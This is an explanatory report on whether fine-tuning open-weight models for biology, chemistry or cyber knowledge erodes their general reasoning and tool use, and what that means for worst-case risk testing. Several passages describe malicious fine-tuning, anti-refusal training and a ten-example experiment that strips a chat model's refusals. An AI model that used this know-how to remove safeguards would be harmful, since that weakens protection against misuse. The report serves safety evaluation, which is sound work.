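# Loss of general reasoning and agentic skill after fine-tuning for biology, chemistry or cyber knowledge

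## Background: training a model for a hazardous field, and the tests used to judge it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. People can then run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Before release, some developers now act as an attacker would and fine-tune their own model in biology, chemistry or computer security to estimate how much harm a modified copy could help cause.

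Training a model in one field can make it better at answering questions about that field but worse at planning, following instructions and using software tools. If that happens, the evaluator's "worst case" model may be less capable than the original.

### Why evaluators retrain a model before releasing it

A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model, filter its inputs and outputs, fix faults and withdraw the model if necessary. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that little of this control remains after an open release. Users can switch off any external filter, train away the model's refusals and share the result, and nobody can recall the copies. When the paper was written, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month, and people had already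 fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Most retraining is ordinary and welcome. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) points developers to the software for tuning the model further, and Amazon (2026) promoted its open-weight model Ergo partly by saying that customers can customise it with their own data. But because others can retrain an open-weight model, the developer's tests before release cover only one of the many versions that people may end up using.

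*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that earlier open-weight releases reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the released version. Refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. The released gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it declined to answer them. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that fine-tuning can often undo this kind of protection cheaply, though the effort varies.

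Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). It combines anti-refusal training, which makes the model willing to answer, with domain-specific capability training, which tries to make it better at the subject. They assume an attacker who is technically skilled and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The main concern is that domain training will erode general skill, because it involves heavy training on narrow material, though anti-refusal training could also do some damage.

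In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They say ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour. Most people who download a model will never train anything, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that one capable team can modify a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

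Capability elicitation is evaluators' term for trying to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or training. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) compares this sort of work to crash testing for cars. The practice is new, and Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has since run a fine-tuning study on its Inkling models, and its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests on variants with their refusals suppressed. Evaluators of closed models run related tests. The versions SecureBio tested for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) included an unreleased one without biological safeguards.

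### How further training works

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained research models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens. Developers then train the pretrained model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and call tools. Fine-tuning for a field usually starts from the model that results.

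Continued pretraining resumes the model's original training with text from one field. For tax law, the text is statutes, court rulings and the tax authority's manuals. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This minimises −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the text. The model can learn the vocabulary and facts of tax law this way, but it gets little or no practice at carrying out requests, because manuals and rulings contain hardly any.

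Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same arithmetic to requests paired with answers written by a person or another model. The training loss is normally summed over only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to produce that answer when it sees that request. Training on one-line replies to tax questions therefore gives the model very different practice from training on complete records in which someone opens a client's files, runs a calculation, notices a mistake and fixes it.

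Preference optimisation works from comparisons: for each request the trainer has two answers and a verdict on which is better. The common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It minimises

−log σ( β · [ log π(better)/π₀(better) − log π(worse)/π₀(worse) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the better answer and away from the worse one, relative to the frozen copy. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy. Developers mostly use the method to shape how a model answers, less often to teach it facts.

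In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts and a reward scores them. For tax work, the reward might come from a program that checks whether a return's final figure is correct. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. An attempt can include dozens of steps with tools before it receives a single score, so RL can train planning and recovery from errors directly if the trainer sets tasks that need them. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on RL, with SFT as a side experiment.

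Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a way to do any of the above with fewer computing resources. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds, so the model computes with W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices) adjusts about 131,000, under 1% as many. This reduction lets people with modest hardware fine-tune models.

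Before any of these methods existed, researchers suspected that training a model on new material could damage what it had already learned. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the addition facts involving one, then those involving two, and found that its performance on the first set collapsed. Researchers now call this effect catastrophic forgetting.

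### Knowledge tests and end-to-end tasks

Evaluators judge a specialised model with two kinds of test. A knowledge test is a set of questions that the model answers in one reply, often by picking a letter. For example, a harmless question from computer security might be "Which of these is a hash function: AES, RSA, SHA-256 or Diffie–Hellman?", to which the model replies "SHA-256".

The best-known test of this type for hazardous fields is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, covering biology, chemistry and cyber. O'Brien and colleagues describe its biology part as a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions, written by specialists, on knowledge that is harmless in itself but serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would score about 25%. CTIBench is a similar test for cyber threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. It combines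 multiple-choice questions with short exercises, such as matching the description of a software flaw to its standard category.

Knowledge tests require little beyond knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction training for their own models, reasoning that single-turn question answering does not need a fluent chatbot or an agent. Their unfiltered model still scored about 50% on the biology part of WMDP.

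An end-to-end task requires a model to use tools over many dependent steps and is scored only on the final result. In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the solver has to find and submit the flag, a short string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable program or website. Wallace and colleagues took their CTFs from public competitions and graded most of them as high-school, collegiate or professional level. They also used cyber ranges, which are emulated computer networks where the model has to explore and chain several operations together. The ranges are longer and harder than the CTFs, but simpler than a real company's network.

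Biology has acquired tests of this sort more recently. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes a benign one in which the model must write a program for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA by a standard laboratory method. The model gets a command line, Python, web search and a simulator of the robot. A grading program checks whether the code runs and whether the volumes, reagents and incubation step are correct. Human experts given up to five hours averaged 0.20 out of 1, while two of the AI models scored perfectly on all ten runs.

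Some of what went wrong in that task had little to do with biology. When Liu and colleagues moved to a real robot, the errors in the code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high were usually in details, such as the exact name of a plastic plate in the robot's software. The model typically fixed them after seeing the error message once, and all three assemblies worked. Its success rate had been lower in simulation, and the researchers suspect that it did not always check its work there, even though it had access to the simulator. Checking one's work is part of agentic skill, which is the ability to plan, call tools, read their output, follow instructions and recover from errors over many steps.

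The same gap turns up in security. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level single-step challenges at least once, yet did not complete full end-to-end scenarios. It could often do the pieces and could not consistently put them together. (Irregular was testing the model as Meta built it, so this is evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things, and no evidence about fine-tuning.)

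### Tests of general skill

To find out whether specialised training has cost a model anything, an evaluator also needs tests from outside the field. Four of them come up again and again in this literature:

- IFEval measures instruction following with demands that a program can check, such as "write more than 400 words" or "use no commas".
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, measures tool calls: whether the model picks the right function and fills in its inputs correctly.
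- MMLU measures broad knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy.
- GPQA consists of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily give the answer. Developers usually report a harder subset called GPQA Diamond.

MMLU and GPQA are closer to knowledge tests than to end-to-end tasks, though GPQA also requires a good deal of reasoning. In the Thinking Machines model card, nine open and closed models score between 86.7% and 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, but between 51.3% and 89.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the model works through tasks at a command line. Inkling and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 are within a point of each other on GPQA Diamond, but Inkling scores more than twelve points higher on Terminal-Bench. A fine-tuned model may therefore keep its GPQA score and still have lost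 skills that GPQA barely tests.

### The hypothesis in three parts

The idea that domain training backfires contains three claims, though people often state it as one. Here, "base model" means the model before the specialised training.

1. Training a model on a hazardous field raises its scores on knowledge tests in that field.
2. The same training lowers its general skills, such as planning, instruction following and tool use.
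3. On end-to-end tasks in the field, the loss of general skill can outweigh the gain in knowledge, so that the specialised model completes fewer tasks than its base model.

A gain in field knowledge and a loss of general skill need separate evidence. Asking the model the same questions before and after training is enough to show the gain, provided the training data did not contain those questions or close copies of them. Showing the loss requires testing both versions of the model on material outside the field, with the same prompts and tools. Comparing the specialised model with another company's model can't show the loss, because the two may already have differed before the training.

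Only end-to-end tasks within the field can show whether the loss outweighs the gain, which cannot be predicted from either of the other results. A model might drop five points on IFEval and still solve more CTF challenges, if it had previously lacked security knowledge. It might also gain ten points on WMDP but solve fewer challenges, if it already failed by mishandling its tools and now does so more often. Because the third claim uses the word "can", one careful experiment in which a specialised model did worse on whole tasks would prove it. An evaluator would still not know how often this happens, how large the loss tends to be, or whether better training would have avoided it.

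## Why a knowledge score can rise while success on whole tasks falls

A model can learn something useful about a field and still complete fewer tasks in it. In a long task, the model may need a piece of knowledge only a few times, but it has to be reliable at every step, so a small loss of reliability per step can outweigh the gain in knowledge.

### A simple model of a long task

Suppose a task needs field knowledge at m steps, and the model has the right knowledge at each of them with probability k. The task also has n steps of execution, such as running a command or reading a file, and the model gets each of these right with probability e. If everything has to go right, the chance of finishing is

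kᵐ × eⁿ

In a hypothetical example, a task has 3 knowledge steps and 20 execution steps, and training on the field raises k from 0.70 to 0.85 but lowers e from 0.98 to 0.93.

| | k | e | k³ | e²⁰ | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.343 | 0.668 | 23% |
| Specialised model | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.614 | 0.234 | 14% |
| Specialised model with execution unharmed | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.614 | 0.668 | 41% |

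The specialised model would score fifteen points higher than the original on a knowledge test and so look more dangerous, yet it finishes the task less often. An evaluator who reported its 14% success rate as the worst case would underestimate the risk, because the original model already succeeds more often and an attacker who added the knowledge without reducing the model's general skills could reach 41%.

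The specialised model breaks even when 0.85³ × e²⁰ equals 0.70³ × 0.98²⁰, which gives

e = 0.98 × (0.70 / 0.85)^(3/20) ≈ 0.952

So its error rate per step can rise from 2% to about 4.8% before the training does net harm. In the example it rose to 7%.

The exponent 3/20 is the number of knowledge steps divided by the number of execution steps. The more execution steps a task has per knowledge step, the less damage to execution it takes to cancel the knowledge gain. With the same values of k and e, the specialised model succeeds more often than the base model on tasks with up to 11 execution steps and less often from 12 onwards. With 5 execution steps, it would finish 43% of the time, against 31% for the base model. An evaluator comparing the same two models could therefore see an improvement on short tasks and a decline on long ones.

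### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the agent never recovers from an error. Neither is true of real agents.

Errors tend to cluster. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten CTF challenges, with a limit of 60 steps and credit for intermediate checkpoints. The test left out expensive models, so the scores are not an upper limit for current AI. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. Most progress came in the first 20 steps, after which the agents tended to get lost. Some repeated the same failing command, and others started over or redid work because they had not saved their results. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors than the formula predicts, but it also makes the bad runs harder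 to rescue.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute many of the failures to poor planning, weak use of memory and a failure to adapt, rather than to missing security knowledge. This is their interpretation of the logs, and they did not test it by giving the agents the missing facts.

Recovery matters more to the comparison. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its execution errors, its effective e becomes 1 − (1 − e)(1 − r). If both models in the example repair half their errors, the base model finishes 28% of the time and the specialised one 30%. The specialised model does better once r exceeds about 0.43, because it has more errors to repair and so gains more from retries. Above that point, its extra knowledge outweighs its remaining execution errors.

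But noticing and repairing errors is part of agentic skill, so the training may weaken that too. If the base model repairs half its errors and the specialised model repairs a tenth, the base model is ahead again, by 28% to 17%.

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, measured this kind of recovery by counting how often a model took a correct action straight after a mistake. They built an environment in which agents use 1,780 software tools to solve problems in physics, chemistry, materials science and biology. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 40% of the time at steps 2–3, 57% at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, started at 29%, fell to 10% and stayed low. No single value of r describes either model, and the small one would probably gain little from being allowed to retry.

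Looking facts up instead favours the base model. If a search tool raises k to 0.95 for both models, the base model finishes 57% of the time and the specialised one only 20%, because the specialised model no longer knows more but is still worse at carrying out the steps. O'Brien and colleagues found evidence that supplied text can substitute for learned knowledge. They wrote a 1,000-question biology test that a model could take with or without the relevant passage. Models that had never seen this material in pretraining still did well when given the passage. However, the test was multiple choice and supplied the right passage, whereas an agent would have to find it, which is another execution step.

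### Knowing and doing in security tests

Security research provides direct evidence that a model's knowledge doesn't always match its success on tasks. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a test called CTFKnow from 1,084 write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. They had GPT-4 extract the technical points and turn each into two questions, one multiple-choice and one open-ended, for a total of 3,992. They tested five models, none newer than 2024.

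The models answered between 79% and 88% of questions correctly when given answer options, and between 30% and 52% without them. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same with options, at 87% and 86%, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 15 points higher without them. Some of the drop is due to the harder format, since five undergraduate CTF players also fell from 63% to 33%.

Solving actual challenges was harder still. In the earlier studies that Ji and colleagues reviewed, models solved at most 30%, even among simpler problems. In the logs, the agent often had the right idea but failed because it could not install a missing Python library or debug its own script. In one cryptography challenge, the agent correctly saw that it had to factor a large number, but it ran its own factoring programs until time ran out, although it could have looked the number up in a public database.

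Ji and colleagues then tried to help the agent in two separate ways. One was a look-up system that fed it relevant passages from a store of CTF knowledge. The other was a better working environment, with live command-line sessions, stronger tools and hints about using them. GPT-4 Turbo attempted the same 100 challenges under each condition:

| Condition | Challenges solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original environment | 39 |
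| Better environment only | 59 |
| Knowledge look-up only | 61 |
| Both | 73 |

Both kinds of help mattered about equally, which fits the idea that a task needs both knowledge and execution. But their effects did not simply multiply. If they had done so independently, the two together should have produced about 92 solved challenges. Probably either kind of help was enough to solve some of the same challenges, while others remained unsolved even with both. The researchers made only one attempt at each challenge, so differences of two or three solved challenges are not worth interpreting.

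These models are old, and today's are much stronger. In the same paper, OpenAI's o1-preview already solved 11 of the 27 challenges that GPT-4 Turbo had missed with both kinds of help. But the relationship between the tests still applies, since a model can score high on multiple-choice questions about a field and complete a much lower share of whole tasks.

More recent work shows the same pattern. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One benchmark in the survey, PentestEval, divides the job into six stages. Models averaged 0.41 on the separate stages, but fully autonomous agents completed the whole job less than 6% of the time. The stage scores combine several different measures, so they can't be multiplied as if they were probabilities,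 but the drop is in the direction that the simple model predicts.

One very weak stage can also cause such a drop. On CyberGym-E2E, another benchmark in the survey, the success rate was 82.3% when the agent only had to write a patch, and 7.6% when it had to discover the flaw, demonstrate it and then patch it. He et al. identify discovery as the main bottleneck. An evaluator who sees only the final result cannot tell whether a task failed because of one very weak stage or many slightly unreliable ones.

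### Longer tasks in science and biology

Shen and colleagues sorted their 259 science tasks by length, which tests the eⁿ part of the formula more directly, though more roughly. Averaged over all the models, success was 47.4% on tasks of up to three steps, 28.0% on tasks of four to seven, and 16.4% on tasks of eight or more. A constant success rate of 0.79 per step would give similar figures of 49% for three steps, 27% for five and a half, and 15% for eight. The check is rough because each group covers a range of lengths and the longer tasks may also be harder at each step.

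Short tasks can hide large differences between models. On the shortest tasks, of up to three steps, GPT-5 solved 58.8% and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct solved 57.1%. On the longest, GPT-5 solved 34.6% and Qwen only 4.6%.

Models that do well on knowledge tests can also do well on whole tasks. Earlier work had shown models outperforming experts on difficult virology questions. To test whether that knowledge carried over to work with tools, Liu and colleagues ran eight models through the three tasks of ABC-Bench. The knowledge largely carried over to these tasks, and the models beat the median human expert on every one they did not refuse.

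ABC-Bench can also reveal failures that a question set would miss. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 out of 1 at designing DNA fragments for a standard assembly method, but 0.51 at writing code for a robot to carry out the same method. The two tasks share much of the underlying biology, but the robot task adds practical details that the model can get wrong even if it understands the method.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can do most of the benchmark's work by writing code, so a high score is weak evidence of other laboratory skills. Coding may also have lowered the human experts' scores, because they would normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software. The tasks award partial credit, so a mistake lowers the score less than it would in an all-or-nothing CTF challenge.

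### The limits of WMDP as a proxy

In biology, WMDP is the usual but imperfect way to estimate something like k. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right. Their unfiltered model scored only about four percentage points higher.

They made two stricter versions to get around this. For the first, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they hid the options, measured how probable the model found each possible answer separately, and compared the results. The model never sees the options together in this version, so it can't use tricks such as picking the longest one.

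Another of their experiments shows that a score can rise without a gain in knowledge. They trained models on documents they had deliberately filled with false biology, expecting the scores to fall. The scores often rose in models that had never seen the real material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology was enough to help the models exploit patterns in the questions.

A higher WMDP score after training therefore doesn't prove that the model knows more. Suppose the specialised model's improvement in the worked example came entirely from better guessing. Its real k would still be 0.70, and with its weaker execution it would finish 8% of tasks instead of 14%.

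Even a perfect measure of k would leave e unknown. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP's biology questions test factual knowledge, and that dangerous capability may also require skills such as using tools and interpreting images. They chose the format because it was standard and cheap to run at scale. Those are sensible reasons to use it for studying what a model has learned from its pretraining data, but much weaker reasons to use the score for predicting which tasks an agent can complete.

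### A gap between two tests is not forgetting

The gaps described so far are not evidence that a model has forgotten anything. The base model in the worked example has the right knowledge 70% of the time but finishes 23% of its tasks, before any fine-tuning. Similarly, the same version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 86% on CTFKnow and solved 39 challenges.

Only a before-and-after comparison of the same model can show forgetting. Wallace and colleagues made such comparisons for gpt-oss, and Shen and colleagues did so for Qwen3-VL-8B. The original Qwen model solved 23.4% of the science tasks. Its score fell to 18.5% after fine-tuning on records of everyday tool use, such as searching the web and managing files and calendars, but rose to 30.1% after fine-tuning on records of scientific tool use.

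The first of these results is a real loss on whole tasks, and it came from training meant to teach tool use. Shen and colleagues interpret it as negative transfer, meaning that habits from one kind of tool work interfered with another. The result does not show that training on a field's facts would also cause such a loss.

The second result is close to what the simple model predicts when training improves execution. The science-trained model's score rose only from 44.4% to 45.5% on the shortest tasks, but from 7.0% to 20.3% on tasks of eight steps or more. Its training records included failed tool calls followed by corrected ones, and when the researchers left those out, the overall score reached only 26.6%. Practice at recovering from errors seems to have accounted for a good part of the gain.

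### When knowledge is the bottleneck

In the worked example, training was a mistake because the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed. Training with the same side effects can be a large improvement for a base model that starts with less knowledge. If k starts at 0.30, the base model finishes under 2% of its tasks, while the same specialised model, with its damaged execution, finishes 14%. The specialised model would finish more tasks than this base model as long as its e stayed above 0.84.

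One study in He and colleagues' survey shows how far missing information can hold an agent back. GPT-4 attempted 15 real software vulnerabilities that had become public after its training ended. With a description of the vulnerability it succeeded on 87% of them, and without the description on 7%. Its execution was good enough for most of the set, so almost everything depended on whether it knew what it was looking for. (The researchers supplied the information in the prompt, so this was not a test of fine-tuning.)

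Specialised training can also improve performance on whole tasks. He and colleagues describe an open-weight model that more than doubled its base model's completion rate on a shared penetration-testing benchmark after fine-tuning on worked examples. Another improved on its base by 13.1 percentage points across three sets of CTF challenges. Both were trained on accounts of complete solutions, so they may have learned procedure as well as facts, and the results don't show how much each contributed. He and colleagues warn that some of the CTF gain may also come from familiarity with the format, because the training material and the test challenges can come from the same competitions.

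A model's overall score can rise while its score on some tasks falls. When Shen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scientific tool use, it improved by 5.5 points overall but dropped 2.3 points on the shortest tasks. That group had only 54 tasks, so the drop amounts to about one task and could easily be chance.

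## Erased, suppressed or unwilling: what a drop in score can mean

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on tax law and its score on a tool-use test falls from 80% to 10%. Even if the training clearly caused the drop, the evaluator can't tell from the score what happened to the skill. This matters for estimating risk, because an attacker could undo some kinds of damage with very little work and might never undo others.

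There are four common explanations:

- Erased: the training has overwritten the ability, and the weights can no longer produce it.
- Suppressed: the weights can still produce the ability, but the usual prompts no longer trigger it.
- Unwilling: the model could do the task but refuses it or stops early.
- Misread: the model does the task, but the test harness (the program that runs the model and marks its output) doesn't recognise the result.

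Several of these causes can contribute to the same drop in score. Misread answers and refusals are worth checking for first because they are quick to find, whereas it may be impossible to prove that an ability has been erased.

### Misread answers and refusals

Reading transcripts is usually enough to catch misread answers. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions, question by question. Some models trained heavily on code put their answers to general questions inside Python programs. Others answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the expected letter. A test harness can mark such answers wrong, and Harmon and colleagues warn that the forgetting they measured in these models depends heavily on how the harness extracts the answer. If rewriting the extraction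 code restores the score, the model still had the knowledge.

A model that no longer keeps to a requested format has lost some of its ability to follow instructions. This matters more when the model uses tools. *ASA* (2026) describes tool calling as a switch defined by a parser, the program that looks for a valid call in the model's output. A small change in the output can stop the tool from running even if the model's internal representation of what to do is intact. An attacker can rewrite the parser, so an evaluator should also try rewriting it before reporting a low score.

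A harness can also prevent tool calls altogether. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model made no tool calls when it also had to keep to a fixed output structure. Training variants of the model on 200 to 6,000 further examples improved tool use under easier conditions, but it stayed at 0% when the two demands were combined. If further training fails to restore a skill, that is therefore only weak evidence that the skill is gone, unless someone has also tried a different harness.

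An evaluator can check for unwillingness by counting refusals and runs that the model ended before reaching its step limit, and should do the same for the base model. A refusal count would keep readers from mistaking the released gpt-oss's score of zero on biology questions for ignorance. The evaluator can also give the model a harmless task that uses the same tools and takes a similar number of steps. If the model finishes that task but abandons the hazardous one, it is more likely to be unwilling than unskilled.

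Willingness can change after very little training. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resisted every harmful request in a standard test. After they trained it on ten examples designed to give it an obedient new identity, it resisted none. Training on ten refusals then brought its resistance back to about 99%. Ten examples seem far too few to re-teach everything the original safety training had taught, so most of it had probably survived. (This model lost its refusals, whereas a refusal that lowers a capability score is one the model has kept or gained. The experiment is still a good illustration of how little training it takes to move a model from one state to the other.)

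### Few-shot prompts and small repairs

Once the evaluator has ruled out refusals and harness problems, they still have to determine whether the ability is suppressed or erased. The easiest test is few-shot prompting, or putting a few solved examples in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, so if performance returns, the model probably had most of the ability already. Harmon and colleagues found that few-shot prompting reduced the problem of answers buried in code.

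A model may still have an ability that few-shot prompting fails to recover. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, trained models to forget chosen material. When the models' performance collapsed generally, five-example prompts did not restore the material, but a short round of retraining did.

An evaluator can test for suppression by briefly fine-tuning the damaged model and seeing whether the skill returns. This test is more sensitive than prompting, but it can mislead because the fine-tuning might teach the skill again. Recovery is good evidence of suppression only if the fine-tuning data could not have taught what the test measures. The evaluator can help rule out reteaching by using very little data and testing the model on material the data did not cover.

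A repair that uses the base model's weights may not show what the damaged model had kept. If averaging the damaged model with its base restores a skill, the skill could have come entirely from the base. The repair can still be useful in practice.

### How Goedel-Prover-V2 lost its tool use and regained it

The clearest test of whether an agentic skill has been suppressed comes from mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 is an open model that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers trained Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, with SFT on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and then with RL on Lean problems.

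*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on the standard single-turn tests of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% before specialisation, 4.6% after SFT, and 18.1% after both SFT and RL. When solving Lean problems, the specialised model did not use its search tool even when explicitly prompted to search.

Chung and colleagues wanted to repair the model using only records of tool use in mathematics. Each record had to show a model searching Lean's library of theorems and then writing a correct proof, but no available model could do both well. Qwen3-32B could search, but only about 0.4% of its proofs passed Lean's check. Goedel-Prover could write proofs but did not search. So the researchers had Qwen3-32B search, discarded its proof and had Goedel-Prover write a new one using the search results. About 21% of the new proofs passed.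 The researchers kept only the records in which the proof was correct and used at least one theorem from the search, about 18,000 in total.

They then fine-tuned the SFT version of Goedel-Prover on 100 of the better records. Its BFCL score rose from 4.6% to 83.8%, although BFCL's functions cover areas like weather, databases and files.

The repair also helped with mathematics. On ProofNet, a set of 186 undergraduate-level problems, the number that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 40 (21.51%) to 48 (25.81%). Of those 48 proofs, 45 used a theorem that the model had found by searching, and 36 used one that it had not mentioned in any attempt without the tool. On MiniF2F, where the model already solved 84% of problems, the repaired version solved 82%. The main benefit seems to have been access to theorems that the model could not recall.

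Chung and colleagues also tried to combine theorem proving with tool use by blending the weights of Goedel-Prover and Qwen3-32B, using a kind of weighted average called SLERP. They tested blends in steps of 10%, from pure Goedel-Prover to pure Qwen. As Qwen's share grew, the blend called tools more reliably but proved fewer theorems, and no blend fully kept both skills. When Harmon and colleagues blended other models, mixing in even a little of the earlier model made performance worse in two of the three cases they tried.

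### How much the repair proves

Chung and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that the mathematical training had suppressed tool use without destroying it. First, more data did not help. The repaired model scored 83.5% on BFCL with 1,000 records and 80.2% with 18,000, whereas a model learning the skill from nothing should have improved with more examples. Second, tool use transferred from one search tool to many unrelated functions. Third, the blended models began to mention tools well before they could call them properly.

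The evidence from the blends is weak because those mentions could have come from Qwen's weights. The argument about data is better, but the researchers varied the number of passes to keep total training roughly comparable. The model went through the set of 100 records 128 times and the set of 18,000 once. The flat scores therefore show that greater variety added little, which is less surprising than getting the same result from a hundredth of the training.

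The transfer is the most convincing of the three, although the formats had more in common than the paper suggests. The instructions in the training records specified a JSON object, with a function name and its arguments, inside a pair of XML tags (XML and JSON are two standard ways of laying out data). The repair therefore gave the model practice in part of the format that BFCL tests, even though the paper contrasts the XML-style calls in its records with BFCL's JSON calls. Still, a hundred theorem searches seem unlikely to have taught the model to choose between unrelated functions and fill in their inputs.

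Qwen3-32B, which uses tools much better than the damaged model, wrote the tool-use part of every record, so Goedel-Prover may have regained the skill partly by imitating the model it came from. A useful control would be to use the same 100 records to train a model that had never learned to use tools. If it also reached about 80%, the records would be teaching the skill, and if it stayed low, suppression would be the better explanation. The source of the records matters less for estimating worst-case risk, since anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model also has the original and could use it to write similar records.

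The study covers one model family and one field. Lean can check proofs automatically, so the researchers could easily discard bad records, which would be much harder in biology. The results show that a drop in tool-use score to near zero can be almost entirely reversible, but not how often that happens or whether it would happen after training in biology.

### Why an intact skill might not appear

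Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan offered one explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They argue that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt is asking for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the training data. In simplified form,

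P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt)

where the sum runs over the tasks that the model might take the prompt to mean. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right when it infers the correct task, and none otherwise. If fine-tuning lowers its chance of inferring the correct task from 95% to 10%, its score falls from about 86% to 9%, though it is as good at the task as before.

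If this is right, a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should restore the old ability. Kotha and colleagues tested this by, for example, translating prompts out of English, the main language of the fine-tuning data, and recovered some of the ability that had seemed lost.

In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) objected that the hypothesis rested on synthetic data and small models, and looked for evidence of it in ordinary language tasks. One of their examples fits the hypothesis very well. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then trained it on other tasks, including sorting questions by topic. When they gave the model a sentence pair again, it answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label.

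Sun and colleagues then collected questions that each model had answered correctly before the later training but got wrong afterwards. For each question, they searched automatically for a string of meaningless text that would produce the right answer when added to the prompt. This worked for more than 90% of the questions. The added text contained no information about the task, so they conclude that the ability was still there.

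The test is less decisive than that figure makes it look. The search looked for a separate suffix for each question and aimed directly at the correct answer or the start of correct reasoning. A powerful enough search might push a model towards a right answer it could not have reached by itself, especially when there are only two or three possible answers. It would help to know how often the same search succeeds on questions the model could never answer.

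In a cleaner test, Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

To find out whether the old facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half, so the copies could not learn the tested facts from the retraining. A copy taken at step 150 got nearly all the held-out questions right, and one taken at the end of training got 96%. They call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model had kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task.

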